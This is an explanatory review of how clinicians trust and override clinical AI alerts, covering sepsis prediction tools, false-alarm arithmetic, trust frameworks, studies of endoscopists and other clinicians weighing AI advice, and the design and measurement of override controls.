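# How override rights, verification steps and second opinions shape trust in clinical AI alerts

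## What a clinical AI alert is and what trusting one means

A clinical AI alert is a message that software sends to hospital staff when its estimate of a patient's risk crosses a threshold. The software is one kind of clinical decision support system, a program that gives clinicians a prediction, classification or recommendation about a patient. Hospitals use these alerts to warn of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail), deterioration on the wards, bleeding, and possible cancers on scans.

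A nurse or doctor has to read the alert and decide what to do about it. This is hard when the alert warns of sepsis but the patient looks well. Hospitals have procedures for such cases that set out who may dismiss the alert, how to check it and whom to ask for a second opinion. A clinician's trust in an alert can come from the tool's past accuracy and from knowing that these procedures exist.

### The life of an alert

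Sepsis tools illustrate this sequence. Aquino's *Using predictive analytics to gauge sepsis risk* (CAP Today, 2019) describes one from Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records. Epic built the model using 350 data elements from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three hospital sites. Once a patient is in a room, the tool scans the record every 15 minutes and uses the model to calculate a percentage score. At the hospital in Aquino's account, a score of 6% in the emergency department, or 8% in an inpatient room, triggers a pop-up warning of sepsis. A hospital could set these thresholds higher or lower.

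Hospitals also choose who sees the warning. Ochsner Health (2024), an American hospital system, runs its model every 15 minutes too, but sorts patients into three levels of risk and sends alerts to nurses, the clinicians who write orders, or both. In its emergency departments, the alerts do not interrupt other work on the screen. A team of virtual nurses may watch a list of patients and step in, and a checklist with a timer shows everyone on the care team the same outstanding tasks.

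An alert can also lead to a meeting. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia uses a sepsis alert that follows fixed rules and involves no AI, but the same response steps would suit an AI tool equally well. The bedside nurse examines the child and records the findings, including neurological state and how quickly colour returns to pressed skin. The record software then calculates from these findings whether the case needs a "huddle". If it does, the nurse calls in the charge nurse and the ordering clinician.

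Whatever route an alert takes, the person who receives it can act on it, look further, or override it. An override is a decision against the system's advice, whether or not the clinician records a reason. Some systems allow an override with a click, while others block the next step until a third party agrees. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes the clinician as the "final filter" for the software's output, and warns that this arrangement assumes people will review the output consistently, which they do not always do.

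### Why an accurate tool can send mostly false alerts

Three figures describe how often a tool is right. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct. Sensitivity and specificity both start from whether the patient has the condition. A clinician who sees an alert doesn't know that yet, so positive predictive value is the figure most relevant to the decision.

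A tool can have high sensitivity and specificity and still send mostly false alerts. If few patients on a ward have sepsis, false alerts for a small share of the patients without it can easily outnumber the true alerts. Repeated scoring makes this worse. Software that scores a patient every 15 minutes produces 96 scores a day, and each could trigger a false alert.

A model can distinguish well between patients with and without a condition and still produce mostly false alerts. COMPOSER, for example, estimates every hour whether a patient will develop sepsis in the next four hours. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* reports that its area under the curve in emergency departments was between 0.938 and 0.945. This is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than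 chance and 1 is perfect. But with the threshold set for 80% sensitivity, the positive predictive value was 20.1%, meaning that about four in five alerts were false.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more cases, because fewer patients with sepsis score high enough to trigger an alert. Epic's own figures, as CAP Today reported them, put the positive predictive value at 16% with a threshold of 4% and at 50% with a threshold of 40%. A newer version of COMPOSER uses a large language model, the type of AI that processes text, to try to limit this tradeoff. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes how COMPOSER's developers lowered the threshold from 0.6 to 0.5 to catch more cases, then used clinical notes for the uncertain scores between 0.5 and 0.75 to limit the extra false alarms.

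If four alerts in five are false, a doctor who never made a mistake would override about 80% of them. A high override rate alone is therefore weak evidence that staff distrust a tool or neglect its warnings. Having to override so many alerts may still do harm. Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning*, a guide for NHS staff, describes alert fatigue, in which people ignore alerts because there have been too many wrong ones, or because they believe there have been. A clinician in that state will dismiss true alerts along with the false ones.

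### Trust, reliance and confidence in one's own decision

Most work on this subject builds on *Trust in automation* (2004), a review by Lee and See, two engineers at the University of Iowa, which dealt with cockpits, ships and factories. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. Beliefs about a tool shape trust, trust shapes a person's intentions, and the person acts on those intentions if circumstances allow.

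Clinicians' trust in an alert doesn't always match how they respond to it. A nurse may trust a sepsis alert but have no time to act on it. Another may think the tool is useless but call the doctor because hospital policy requires it. An observer who counted only the calls would misjudge how much each nurse trusts the tool.

*Trust in Clinical AI* (Browne, Bakker and colleagues, 2022) reserves "reliance" for asking a system for its recommendation and uses "compliance" for following it. Clinicians receive alerts without asking for them, so the broader sense of "reliance" is more convenient here. It also has to cover clinicians who are reassured when no alert arrives. Health Education England's interviewees cautioned that staff under pressure may come to treat the absence of a flag as a sign that the patient is at low risk.

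Confidence in one's own decision is also separate from trust. Lee and See list both as influences on an operator's behaviour. The two can diverge, as in a study of skin conditions reported by Digital Health Insights. People who saw an AI explanation often grew more confident in their answer whether or not the AI was right, and a poor explanation of a wrong recommendation frequently made them surer of the wrong answer. Trained clinicians were much less susceptible. Clinicians also use their own judgement to assess the tool. Those in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, decided how far to trust the software by continually comparing its output with what they would have concluded themselves. With this method, every disagreement counts against the tool at first, even when the tool has detected something the clinician missed.

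Clinicians may tend to accept a system's output too readily, even when it is wrong (automation bias), or to reject it too readily, even when it is right (algorithm aversion). AHRQ distinguishes automation bias from automation complacency, which is poor monitoring of a system that seldom fails, such that a clinician may stop looking for errors. Health Education England adds two biases that depend on what the clinician already thinks. Confirmation bias means uncritically accepting an output that agrees with one's intuition, and rejection bias means dismissing, without proper thought, an output that contradicts it.

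Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. Clinicians cannot apply this definition at the bedside because they do not yet know whether the system is right. The definition also counts lucky decisions as appropriate. A doctor who obeys every alert without looking at the patient will be right whenever the tool is right, and would get a perfect score in a study that examined only correct alerts.

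### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See concluded that people should have calibrated trust in automation, meaning trust that matches what the machine can do. Too much trust leads to misuse and too little to disuse. In their example of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

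They sorted the information people base their trust on into three categories. Performance is what the automation does, including how reliable and predictable it is and how often it has achieved the user's goal. Process is how it works and whether its method suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the user is applying it as they intended. For a sepsis alert, performance would cover how many past warnings proved right. Process would cover the vital signs and laboratory results behind the score. Purpose would include whether the hospital bought the tool to find sick patients sooner or mainly to document compliance with a quality target.

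People use what they know about one basis for trust to make inferences about another. In research that Browne and colleagues review, pathologists wanted to know how many cases, and of what types, an algorithm had been trained on. They regarded the source of its data much as they regarded the place where a colleague had trained. They were using facts about process to guess at performance. Lee and See argue that trust tends to be robust when it has several bases and can be fragile when it has only one. On this view, a doctor who knows only that a tool has a good record may quickly lose trust in it after a bad miss.

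Calibration also depends on what Lee and See call "specificity" (unrelated to the statistical term above), meaning how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A deterioration model might perform well in the emergency department and badly after surgery. A single level of trust in the model would then be wrong in at least one of those settings.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic trust

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) divides well-founded trust into intrinsic trust, which comes from understanding how a model reasons, and extrinsic trust, which comes from evidence about how it behaves. The paper compares this to how patients may trust one doctor because she cites respectable studies for what she says, and another because he has a long history of correct diagnoses or a degree from a school with rigorous examinations.

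Intrinsic trust requires the user to understand the model's actual reasoning, and that reasoning must match the user's idea of good reasoning. If a note beside a sepsis score attributes it to a rising heart rate but something else produced the score, the note meets neither condition.

Extrinsic trust amounts to trust in the evaluation. The evidence may be an expert's opinion of the model, results from live use, or a test set with known answers, but it is useful only to the extent that the patients in the evaluation resemble future patients. Senior clinicians in *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* made a similar point. One cardiologist would not fully trust a tool until it had worked safely on patients in his or her own hospital. A hospital can get that evidence before anyone depends on the tool by running a silent trial, in which it uses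 the system on live patients but hides the output from the staff who treat them.

Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted when the model's actual trustworthiness causes it. Trust that comes from an attractive screen is unwarranted even when the model is good, because it would last even if the predictions got worse. They cite research in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy.

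Kelly (2026), in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, applies the distinction to hospitals, arguing that intrinsic trust gets clinicians to engage with a tool, whereas extrinsic trust should govern whether the hospital deploys it. He proposes that the vendor explicitly promise that the stated probabilities match what happens to patients, that the tool works for each relevant group, and that it signals uncertainty on unfamiliar cases. The vendor would supply the evidence, the health system's governance staff and a clinical safety officer would verify it, and a breach could lead to retraining or suspension. Kelly illustrates the proposal with a prototype and data from 1,068 mental health patients, but does not test whether clinicians trust a tool more under such a contract. An earlier interview study, *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an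 AI-Based Mental Health Model* by Kelly and colleagues (2025), traced how trust formed at a Danish online clinic. Clinicians first made sense of the output, then weighed the risk, and then decided to rely on it under certain conditions.

Survey answers suggest that clinicians highly value understanding how an AI works. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a study of acute care, 79% of respondents agreed that knowing how an AI generates its output increases trust, and 47% agreed that AI systems give reliable and accurate insights. The study interprets this gap as a sign that trust depends more on transparency than on assumed reliability. That seems too strong, because the two questions are about different things, and people can say that an explanation would help them even if it doesn't change what they do.

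### Procedural trust

Some of what clinicians want fits neither heading. A nurse practitioner in the same acute-care study said that staff should be able to override a supportive tool's recommendation, and another participant described the right attitude as "trust, but verify". These conditions concern the setting in which people use the tool. *Clinical AI is Not (Yet) Trustworthy-But It Could Be* likewise argues that accuracy alone cannot explain trust in clinical AI, and points to governance and institutional norms.

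This can be called procedural trust, though the term is not settled. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (Duenser and Douglas, 2023) applies the term to AI and defines it as trust that relies on procedures and other formal systems to limit the risk of trusting. The procedures it describes mostly bind the developer, who signals trustworthiness by complying with regulations or ethical principles. *The Multidimensionality of Trust* (Stern and Coleman, 2015), which is about managing natural resources, also uses the term, and both papers list it alongside dispositional, rational and affinitive trust. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study outside medicine, instead distinguishes operational, engineering, statistical and containment-based trust. Its example of operational trust is a crew-planning system in which a human user approves each suggestion.

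For clinical alerts, procedural trust can mean confidence that rests on the procedures around a tool rather than on its measured accuracy. It has three supports. The first is override authority, the recognised right of a given member of staff to act against the output. The second is a verification step, a check of the alert against the patient, the data or another source before anyone acts. Browne and colleagues report that 82% of radiologists who use BoneXpert, software built to automate bone age rating, still assess the images themselves to some degree. The third support is access to a second opinion from a colleague or another AI system, as in the Philadelphia huddle.

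It is less clear that such procedures produce trust in the tool. Duenser and Douglas note that controls can undermine trust, because people then see good behaviour as a response to the controls. Lee and See observe that trust tends to matter less in organisations that run on fixed procedures, because there is less uncertainty. Jacovi and colleagues go further and hold that there is no trust without perceived risk. A doctor who fully re-examines every patient after every alert risks little from the tool's errors, and may respond to more alerts than before without trusting the tool any more.

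The confidence can also be misplaced. Having an override button reassures staff even if nobody dares to press it, and so does rechecking only the data behind the score. Procedural trust is warranted, in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, only if the procedures catch errors. The person with the right to overrule must be able to use it, the check must add information that the alert did not already contain, and whoever gives the second opinion must be free to disagree.

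## How clinicians weigh an alert that contradicts their judgement

### How far an alert should move a judgement

A worked example shows how much weight clinicians should give an alert when they already have an opinion. Suppose 4% of the patients on a ward have sepsis, and a tool has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Among 1,000 such patients, 40 have sepsis, and the tool flags 32 of them. It also flags 96 of the 960 patients without sepsis. So 32 of the 128 alerts, or 25%, are correct.

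The 25% applies when the clinician knows only that the patient is on the ward. A clinician who has examined the patient should start from their own estimate of the risk instead. The strength of the alert as evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is the share of patients with sepsis who trigger it divided by the share of patients without sepsis who trigger it. Here that is 80% divided by 10%, or 8. The clinician converts the starting estimate to odds, multiplies by 8, and converts the result back to a probability. Two doctors can therefore respond correctly to the same alert and still disagree about the patient. A doctor who put the risk at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, moves to 8 to 99, which is about 7.5%. A doctor who put it at 30%, or odds of 3 to 7, moves to 24 to 7, which is about 77%.

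Whether each doctor should treat depends on the treatment threshold, the risk above which treating is better than holding off. A threshold of 10% means that the clinician considers leaving a patient with sepsis untreated nine times as bad as treating a patient without it. With that threshold, the doctor at 7.5% is right to overrule the alert, even though it raised that doctor's estimate of the risk sevenfold. The doctor at 77% should treat, but would have treated at 30% without the alert.

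The absence of an alert is also evidence against sepsis. The tool sends no alert for 20% of patients with sepsis and 90% of patients without it, so the likelihood ratio for no alert is about 0.22.

| Clinician's estimate beforehand | After an alert | After no alert |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| 4% | 25% | 0.9% |
| 30% | 77% | 8.7% |
| 40% | 84% | 13% |

With a 10% treatment threshold, the presence or absence of an alert from this tool should determine treatment only when the clinician's starting estimate is between about 1.4% and 33%. Clinicians with a lower estimate should overrule the alert, and those with a higher one should treat even without an alert.

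These calculations assume that the alert adds new information. The likelihood ratio of 8 is an average over everyone on the ward. Suppose a nurse has already raised her estimate to 30% because the patient has a fever and a fast pulse, and the tool's score rests largely on the same two signs. Many patients with those signs will trigger an alert even if they don't have sepsis. If the tool flags 90% of those who have it and 60% of those who don't, the likelihood ratio for these patients is only 1.5, and the nurse's estimate should rise to about 39%. Multiplying by 8 would count the fever and the pulse twice. The same reasoning can justify an override when a doctor knows that the fast pulse that set off the alert comes from pain after surgery. An alert based on a laboratory result nobody has read yet deserves much more weight.

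The doctor's starting estimate also has to be accurate. If 5% of the patients a doctor puts at 1% risk actually have sepsis, the probability of sepsis after an alert is about 30%, and the override that looked justified is a mistake.

### What clinicians say they would do

Clinicians asked how they would handle a surprising alert mostly talk about checking it. In *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement*, Sengul, Yilmaz Akyaz and colleagues (2026) gave 38 intensive-care nurses in Istanbul five scenarios, including one with a persuasive but misleading AI recommendation. One nurse said she would first check the readings on the monitor, because the AI might be working from a wrong number, and then reassess the patient to decide whether the recommendation was needed. In the worked example, checking the monitor tests whether the alert is evidence at all, and reassessing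 the patient adds information that the tool lacks. Another nurse pointed out that nurses question doctors' orders too, so they could hardly follow an AI directly. These answers reflect expectations more than experience, since 35 of the 38 nurses had rarely or never used AI for problems in intensive care.

The acute-care study described earlier has a similar limitation, because it used mock alerts and hypothetical cases. The researchers surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and interviewed 11. One nurse trusted AI only "50%" and still worked through the reasoning independently. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* reports that trust was lower for sicker patients. 75% of respondents would trust an AI recommendation for a stable ward patient, 47% for a deteriorating one, and 44% for a critically ill patient in intensive care.

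The researchers take this to mean that clinicians believe more serious decisions need more human judgement. That is reasonable, since a wrong decision does more harm when the patient is very ill. But sepsis is also more common among sicker patients, so an alert about one of them is more likely to be right if the tool's sensitivity and specificity are the same for them as for other patients. They may not be, because abnormal vital signs are common in intensive care even without sepsis.

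In interviews from the same study, five clinicians worked through a case of septic shock, in which sepsis causes dangerously low blood pressure. They were sceptical of AI for routine early steps, such as the first fluids, and more receptive to it for harder choices later. Five people are too few to be sure, but perhaps clinicians want help when they are unsure of their own answer, however sick the patient is.

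Not all clinicians intend to check an AI tool's advice. *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI* (Cooper, Haroon and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 British professionals, mostly general practitioners, about a proposed tool for choosing treatments for patients with several long-term conditions. One GP assumed that such a tool would have passed the right governance, and would not double-check it because that would "do away with the value of it". A trainee GP would check because they worried that relying on the tool would make for lazy practice.

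### Following part of the advice

*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) found that clinicians respond to AI advice in more varied ways than the choice between accepting and rejecting that much research describes. In the study, 24 intensive-care clinicians at an American hospital system thought aloud while deciding how to treat sepsis patients from past records. Each clinician saw four patients, three of them with AI advice. The AI recommended doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. It was a rebuilt version of the AI Clinician, a well-known model that sorts patients into 750 states and estimates from past records which of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses would best reduce deaths in each state.

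The researchers chose moments when the model's advice differed substantially from what clinicians had most often done. One patient was a 76-year-old woman on a ventilator with low blood pressure. The model recommended more vasopressor and no change in fluids, but the clinicians who treated her had given more fluids and left the vasopressor unchanged. A clinician who sees that advice can accept all of it, reject it, or accept part of it by raising the vasopressor while also giving more fluids.

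Sivaraman and colleagues sorted the clinicians into four patterns:

- **Ignore:** the AI did not affect any of the clinician's decisions.
- **Negotiate:** the clinician weighed the parts of a recommendation separately, and chose which to follow or adjust.
- **Consider:** the clinician either deferred to a recommendation or overrode it.
- **Rely:** the clinician accepted some part of the recommendation in every decision.

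Nobody knows how negotiating affects patients, though it looks sensible. The model scored each combination of fluid and vasopressor, so a clinician who takes only half of the advice ends up with a different combination. The model may have scored that combination lower, although it often gave several options similar scores. The study cannot show which pattern was best, because nobody knows the right treatment for these patients. Agreement with the AI is also hard to interpret. In two of the four cases, most of the senior doctors who saw no AI advice chose exactly what the AI recommended, so clinicians who agreed with it in those cases may have reached the same decision on their own. Adding explanations made clinicians rate the AI as more useful and feel surer of their decisions, but did not appear to change how often they agreed with it.

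Clinicians can also split their response to a sepsis alert, although it is a simpler message than a pair of doses. For the doctor whose estimate rose from 1% to 7.5%, the risk is still below the 10% threshold for treatment but may be well above the level that justifies a blood test. If the doctor orders the test but withholds antibiotics, some hospitals would record this as an override and others as a response.

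### An experiment on Barrett's oesophagus

To judge whether clinicians change their minds at the right moments, researchers need cases with known answers. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) analysed data from a randomised trial in which 22 endoscopists from 12 centres in four countries judged 96 videos of Barrett's oesophagus. In this condition the lining of the lower gullet changes and can become cancerous, and the early signs are hard to see through an endoscope. Pathologists had confirmed every diagnosis from tissue. Forty-five videos showed no abnormal growth, and 51 showed growths that were cancerous or could become so.

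Each endoscopist judged the videos in two rounds, one with AI and one without. They began without AI for one set of 48 videos and with it for the other set. The AI marked suspicious areas with a coloured overlay. The endoscopists could rewatch a video and change their answer during a round. They rated their confidence from 0 to 9 after each judgement.

Roser and colleagues classified 1,034 pairs of decisions by whether the endoscopist's first answer, the AI's output and the endoscopist's final answer were right.

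| First answer | AI output | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 629 | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | 50 | 20 |
| Wrong | Right | 86 | 154 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 79 |

With the AI, the endoscopists changed their answer 122 times, 91 from wrong to right and 31 from right to wrong. By these counts, their accuracy rose from 69% without the AI to 74% with it. The AI was right in 85% of cases, so the endoscopists gained only about a third of the accuracy they would have gained by always copying it.

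The paper's main figure for this shortfall is that endoscopists disregarded correct AI advice and gave a wrong answer in 165 of 1,034 decisions, or nearly 16%. In 154 of these they kept a wrong answer, and in 11 they abandoned a right one. But the 1,034 decisions include hundreds in which the endoscopist and the AI agreed from the start. In the 240 cases where the endoscopist began wrong and the AI was right, the endoscopist kept the wrong answer 64% of the time.

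Conflicts in which the AI was wrong were rarer. In 70 cases the endoscopist started with the right answer and the AI contradicted it, and in 20 of these the endoscopist switched to the wrong one. Endoscopists therefore gave way in 36% of conflicts when the AI was right and 29% when it was wrong. They were wary of it in both situations and not very good at telling them apart. One useful cue was whether the overlay stayed on the screen or flickered. A steady overlay accompanied 82.2% of the successful corrections but only 37.5% of the mistaken ones.

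Some of the 122 changes probably had nothing to do with the AI. In 16 of them, the endoscopist moved away from the answer the AI supported, which suggests that a second look at a difficult video can change someone's mind by itself. No group watched the videos twice without AI, so the study can't show how often this happens. Roser and colleagues write in their abstract that 9% of initially correct diagnoses became incorrect, but the actual share was about 4% (31 of 710). In their table, the 9% is the 11 changes made against correct AI advice, as a share of all 122 changes.

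The researchers suggest that "blind trust" in the AI would have added around 16% more correct assessments. That figure leaves out the 55 cases in which the endoscopists were right and the AI was wrong. Subtracting them reduces the gain to about 11 percentage points. The result also depends on a set of videos in which more than half showed abnormal growth. Such growths are much rarer in ordinary clinics, so a larger share of the AI's positive findings would be false there, for the reason given in the worked example.

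The endoscopists usually kept their own answer when they disagreed with the AI, although those surveyed afterwards rated its predictions as fairly trustworthy. On a five-point scale, the 16 of 22 who responded gave the predictions 3.81 for videos without abnormal growth and 3.44 for videos with it. In interviews, the endoscopists often could not give a specific reason for disregarding the AI and said that it "did not feel right". The nurses in Istanbul could describe exactly what they would check, but they were imagining a patient at the bedside. An endoscopist watching a video has no patient to examine and can only look at the same pictures again.

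### Experts and less experienced clinicians

The less experienced endoscopists made better use of the AI. When the AI was right and they were initially wrong, they corrected themselves in 70 of 183 cases (38%), compared with 16 of 57 (28%) for the experts. The experts were slightly more accurate at first (71% against 68%), but with the AI both groups reached about 74% or 75%. When the AI was wrong and the endoscopists were initially right, the two groups switched to the wrong answer about equally often. Experts were more confident throughout, regardless of how well they performed.

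Roser and colleagues go further and conclude that expert endoscopists were reluctant to trust the AI, possibly out of algorithm aversion. Their evidence is that when the AI was right, experts were significantly more likely than the other endoscopists to switch from a right answer to a wrong one (p = 0.042). This rests on few cases. Experts changed 21 answers when the AI was right, 5 of them from right to wrong, while the other group changed 76, 6 of them from right to wrong. Aversion is also an odd explanation for these switches, because the endoscopist had first given the same answer as the AI. The grouping is inconsistent too, because the paper counts four experts but attributes 282 decisions to experts, and four people with 48 videos each could have made only 192.

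Experienced clinicians may also scrutinise an AI more closely when it shows the factors and data behind its estimates. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) studied 13 kidney and 3 obstetric clinicians at hospitals in China. Each clinician assessed ten cases, five with the AI and five without, for either the risk that a patient with kidney failure would die within a year or the risk of a preterm birth. The AI plotted the patient's risk over time and listed the factors behind it, and users could open the underlying measurements.

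Screen recordings showed that senior clinicians (more than five years' experience) inspected points on the risk curve 2.13 times on average, compared with 0.60 for juniors. They also moved more often between the patient's history and current state (1.69 times compared with 0.40). Zhu and colleagues call this "adversarial verification", in which the expert tests the AI's logic against the data, and suggest that juniors used the display more as a frame for their own analysis. The interviews give this some support, as one chief physician described using the AI as "a process of verification and comparison". But usable recordings came from only nine seniors and three juniors, and clinicians may also hover over a chart because it is hard to read. Several participants complained that the risk plot was cluttered.

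It isn't clear that the extra probing improved accuracy. Accuracy could be compared for only eight kidney clinicians, who were right in 72.5% of cases with the AI and 62.5% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The seniors improved from 56% to 80%, while the juniors fell from 73% to 60%. There were only three juniors, each judging five cases with the AI and five without, so their fall amounts to two fewer correct answers. Confidence did rise significantly across all 16 participants, from 3.29 to 3.71 on a five-point scale. Confidence and accuracy also diverged among the endoscopists, who became less confident but no less accurate when they lost the AI's help in the second round.

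### Trusting the AI when it agrees

Clinicians often say they would trust an AI when its output matches what they already think. For *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 Dutch cardiologists in 2020 and 2021 about an algorithm that uses routine health records to rule out disease of the heart's arteries. Eight of them saw it as a way to clarify or verify their own analysis. Cardiologists said they would rely on it if it confirmed their intuition, and some saw no need for it when they were certain of a patient's risk. One would always overrule it on a gut feeling that something was wrong. Because the tool is meant to spare patients unnecessary scans, that kind of override mostly leads to an extra scan. The same habit would be more dangerous with a sepsis alert, which a clinician might dismiss on a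 gut feeling that the patient is fine.

Cooper and colleagues report similar answers from the British professionals. Of the 20, 11 would be comfortable trusting the tool if it suggested a familiar course of action in line with usual practice. Others were wary, especially of unfamiliar suggestions. Yet 16 thought such a tool could teach them something, and that an unexpected output might prompt them to learn.

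This selective trust is partly reasonable. Suppose a doctor gives a new sepsis tool a 50% chance of being as good as the one in the worked example and a 50% chance of being useless, sending the same number of alerts but at random. If it flags a patient whom the doctor had given a 30% chance of sepsis, the chance that the tool is good should rise to about 71%. If it flags a patient whom the doctor had given a 1% chance, it should fall only to about 46%. Even a good tool sends mostly false alerts about patients at such low risk, so one surprising alert is very weak evidence against the tool, and a doctor who writes it off for that reason has overreacted. This assumes that the doctor's own estimates are sound. If they are not, the doctor will trust the tool more when it shares their mistakes and less when it catches them.

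Clinicians who trust an alert only when it agrees with them lose most of its benefit. If a doctor already plans to treat, the alert only makes that doctor surer. It can change the patient's care when it contradicts a doctor who was not going to treat. Drogt and colleagues add that trained intuition and AI outputs can rest on different evidence. That is a reason to take disagreement seriously, because a second source is most useful when it draws on something the clinician has not already weighed.

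Some clinicians accept disagreement if the AI's reasons seem plausible. One doctor in the study by Zhu and colleagues usually concentrated on albumin and potassium in kidney patients, but the AI gave weight to sodium and parathyroid hormone. She said that this "opened up my thinking" and would prompt her to look into the literature. A chief physician distrusted the same system when it gave priority to cystatin C, a marker of kidney function, in a way that contradicted conventional knowledge. Both judged the AI's reasons by what they already believed, which will screen out nonsense but can also screen out correct findings that are unfamiliar. Another chief physician had firmer grounds for distrust, because the system's written summary mentioned digestive disease in a patient whose record showed a value of zero for it, an error anyone could confirm.

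## Override controls and their effects

The endoscopists who watched videos of Barrett's oesophagus could disregard the AI without telling anyone. Hospital software often requires more of a clinician who disagrees with an alert, from a click to a phone call. These override controls determine how much effort disagreeing takes and what evidence of the disagreement remains.

### From a passive display to a locked order

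The weakest control is a passive display, such as an icon or a line of text in the patient's record. The clinician can ignore it without doing anything. The software can log whether anyone opened it, but if nobody did, the log doesn't show whether the doctor saw it and disagreed or never noticed it.

A dismissible pop-up covers part of the screen until the clinician acts on it or closes it, and the software records the click. This control fails when closing the window becomes a reflex. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia, who described several kinds of alert fatigue. Sometimes they did not notice an alert, sometimes they processed it superficially, and sometimes they had to work hard to understand it, and the software could record the same click in all three cases.

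Some pop-ups also require clinicians to enter a reason for an override before they can continue. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of alerts in the software that doctors use to order drugs. The most common reasons were "will monitor" and that the patient had tolerated the drug before. A colleague can check past tolerance against the patient's history, but a stored "will monitor" doesn't show whether anyone monitored the patient. In several of the studies, clinicians could also choose "other" and leave the text box empty.

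A snooze silences an alert for a set time. *Non-linear association between AKI alert detection rate by physicians and medical costs* describes one for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The alert appears whenever a clinician with the authority to write orders opens the patient's chart. Once that clinician agrees or disagrees with the diagnosis, the software hides the alert from them for 48 hours, but colleagues still see it. The log therefore records the clinician's opinion of the diagnosis, which a simple dismissal would not provide, as well as any treatment they order. The patient could get worse during the 48 hours, and colleagues who see the alert may assume that the first clinician has dealt with it.

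A hard stop blocks the action. In the strictest form, the clinician cannot override it, which is dangerous when the rule is wrong for the patient. The log contains only the blocked order and whatever the clinician did next. Other hard stops can be overridden if a third party agrees. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* gives the example of a call to a pharmacist or a medical specialist. The hospital can then record a second person's decision, but override authority moves from the treating clinician to someone who may know more about the drug and less about the patient. The arrangement fails if nobody answers the phone or if the person who answers approves every request.

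Researchers do not use the term "hard stop" consistently. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) uses it only for alerts that either prevent the action or require a third party's permission. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* uses it for any prompt that a prescriber must answer before continuing. A hospital that reports good results from "hard stops" in this looser sense may only have added a question for prescribers to answer.

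### What an override rate measures

Most research on overrides concerns medication alerts, which use fixed rules rather than AI and appear when, for example, a doctor orders two drugs that interact. The override rate is the share of alerts whose advice the clinician went against, but studies differ in what they count as an override. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), which examined 22 systematic reviews, counted dismissals, limited responses and failures to respond. Under that definition, the rate can rise because doctors reject alerts or because they don't see them.

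In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. Depending on the study, reviewers, often pharmacists or physicians, judged 29.4% to 100% of overrides appropriate. Override rates are a poor guide to appropriateness, as a study by Nanji and colleagues shows. HealthExec's *Study: Providers override half of CDS alerts* reports that prescribers in that study overrode 82,889 of 157,483 alerts, or 53%, and that about half of the overrides were appropriate. The table combines the study's override rates for six types of alert with the appropriateness figures that Poly and colleagues give for it. The last column multiplies the override rate by the share of overrides judged inappropriate to estimate how often an alert led to an inappropriate override.

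| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides, as a share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 5% |
| Allergy | 77% | 92% | 6% |
| Cheaper or preferred drug available | 85% | 57% | 37% |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% | 48% |
| Drug interaction | 60% | 12% | 53% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 69% |

Prescribers overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts almost equally often, but nearly all the allergy overrides were right and most of the kidney overrides were wrong. A hospital that looked only at override rates might weaken both alerts. Weakening the kidney alerts would do more harm, because prescribers more often needed to follow them.

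The table also suggests that these prescribers had not stopped reading alerts altogether. Ray and colleagues argue that fatigue would be a more likely explanation if clinicians overrode all types of alert at similar rates. When rates differ by type, clinicians may be misjudging particular alerts. Showing those alerts less often would not correct the misjudgement, but explaining the danger more clearly might.

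Override rates also vary between prescribers. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covered alerts about drugs that can be unsafe when the kidneys work poorly. Prescribers overrode 78.2% of these alerts overall, but the rate was 90.5% among the 40 of 584 prescribers who triggered almost half of the alerts, and 70% among everyone else.

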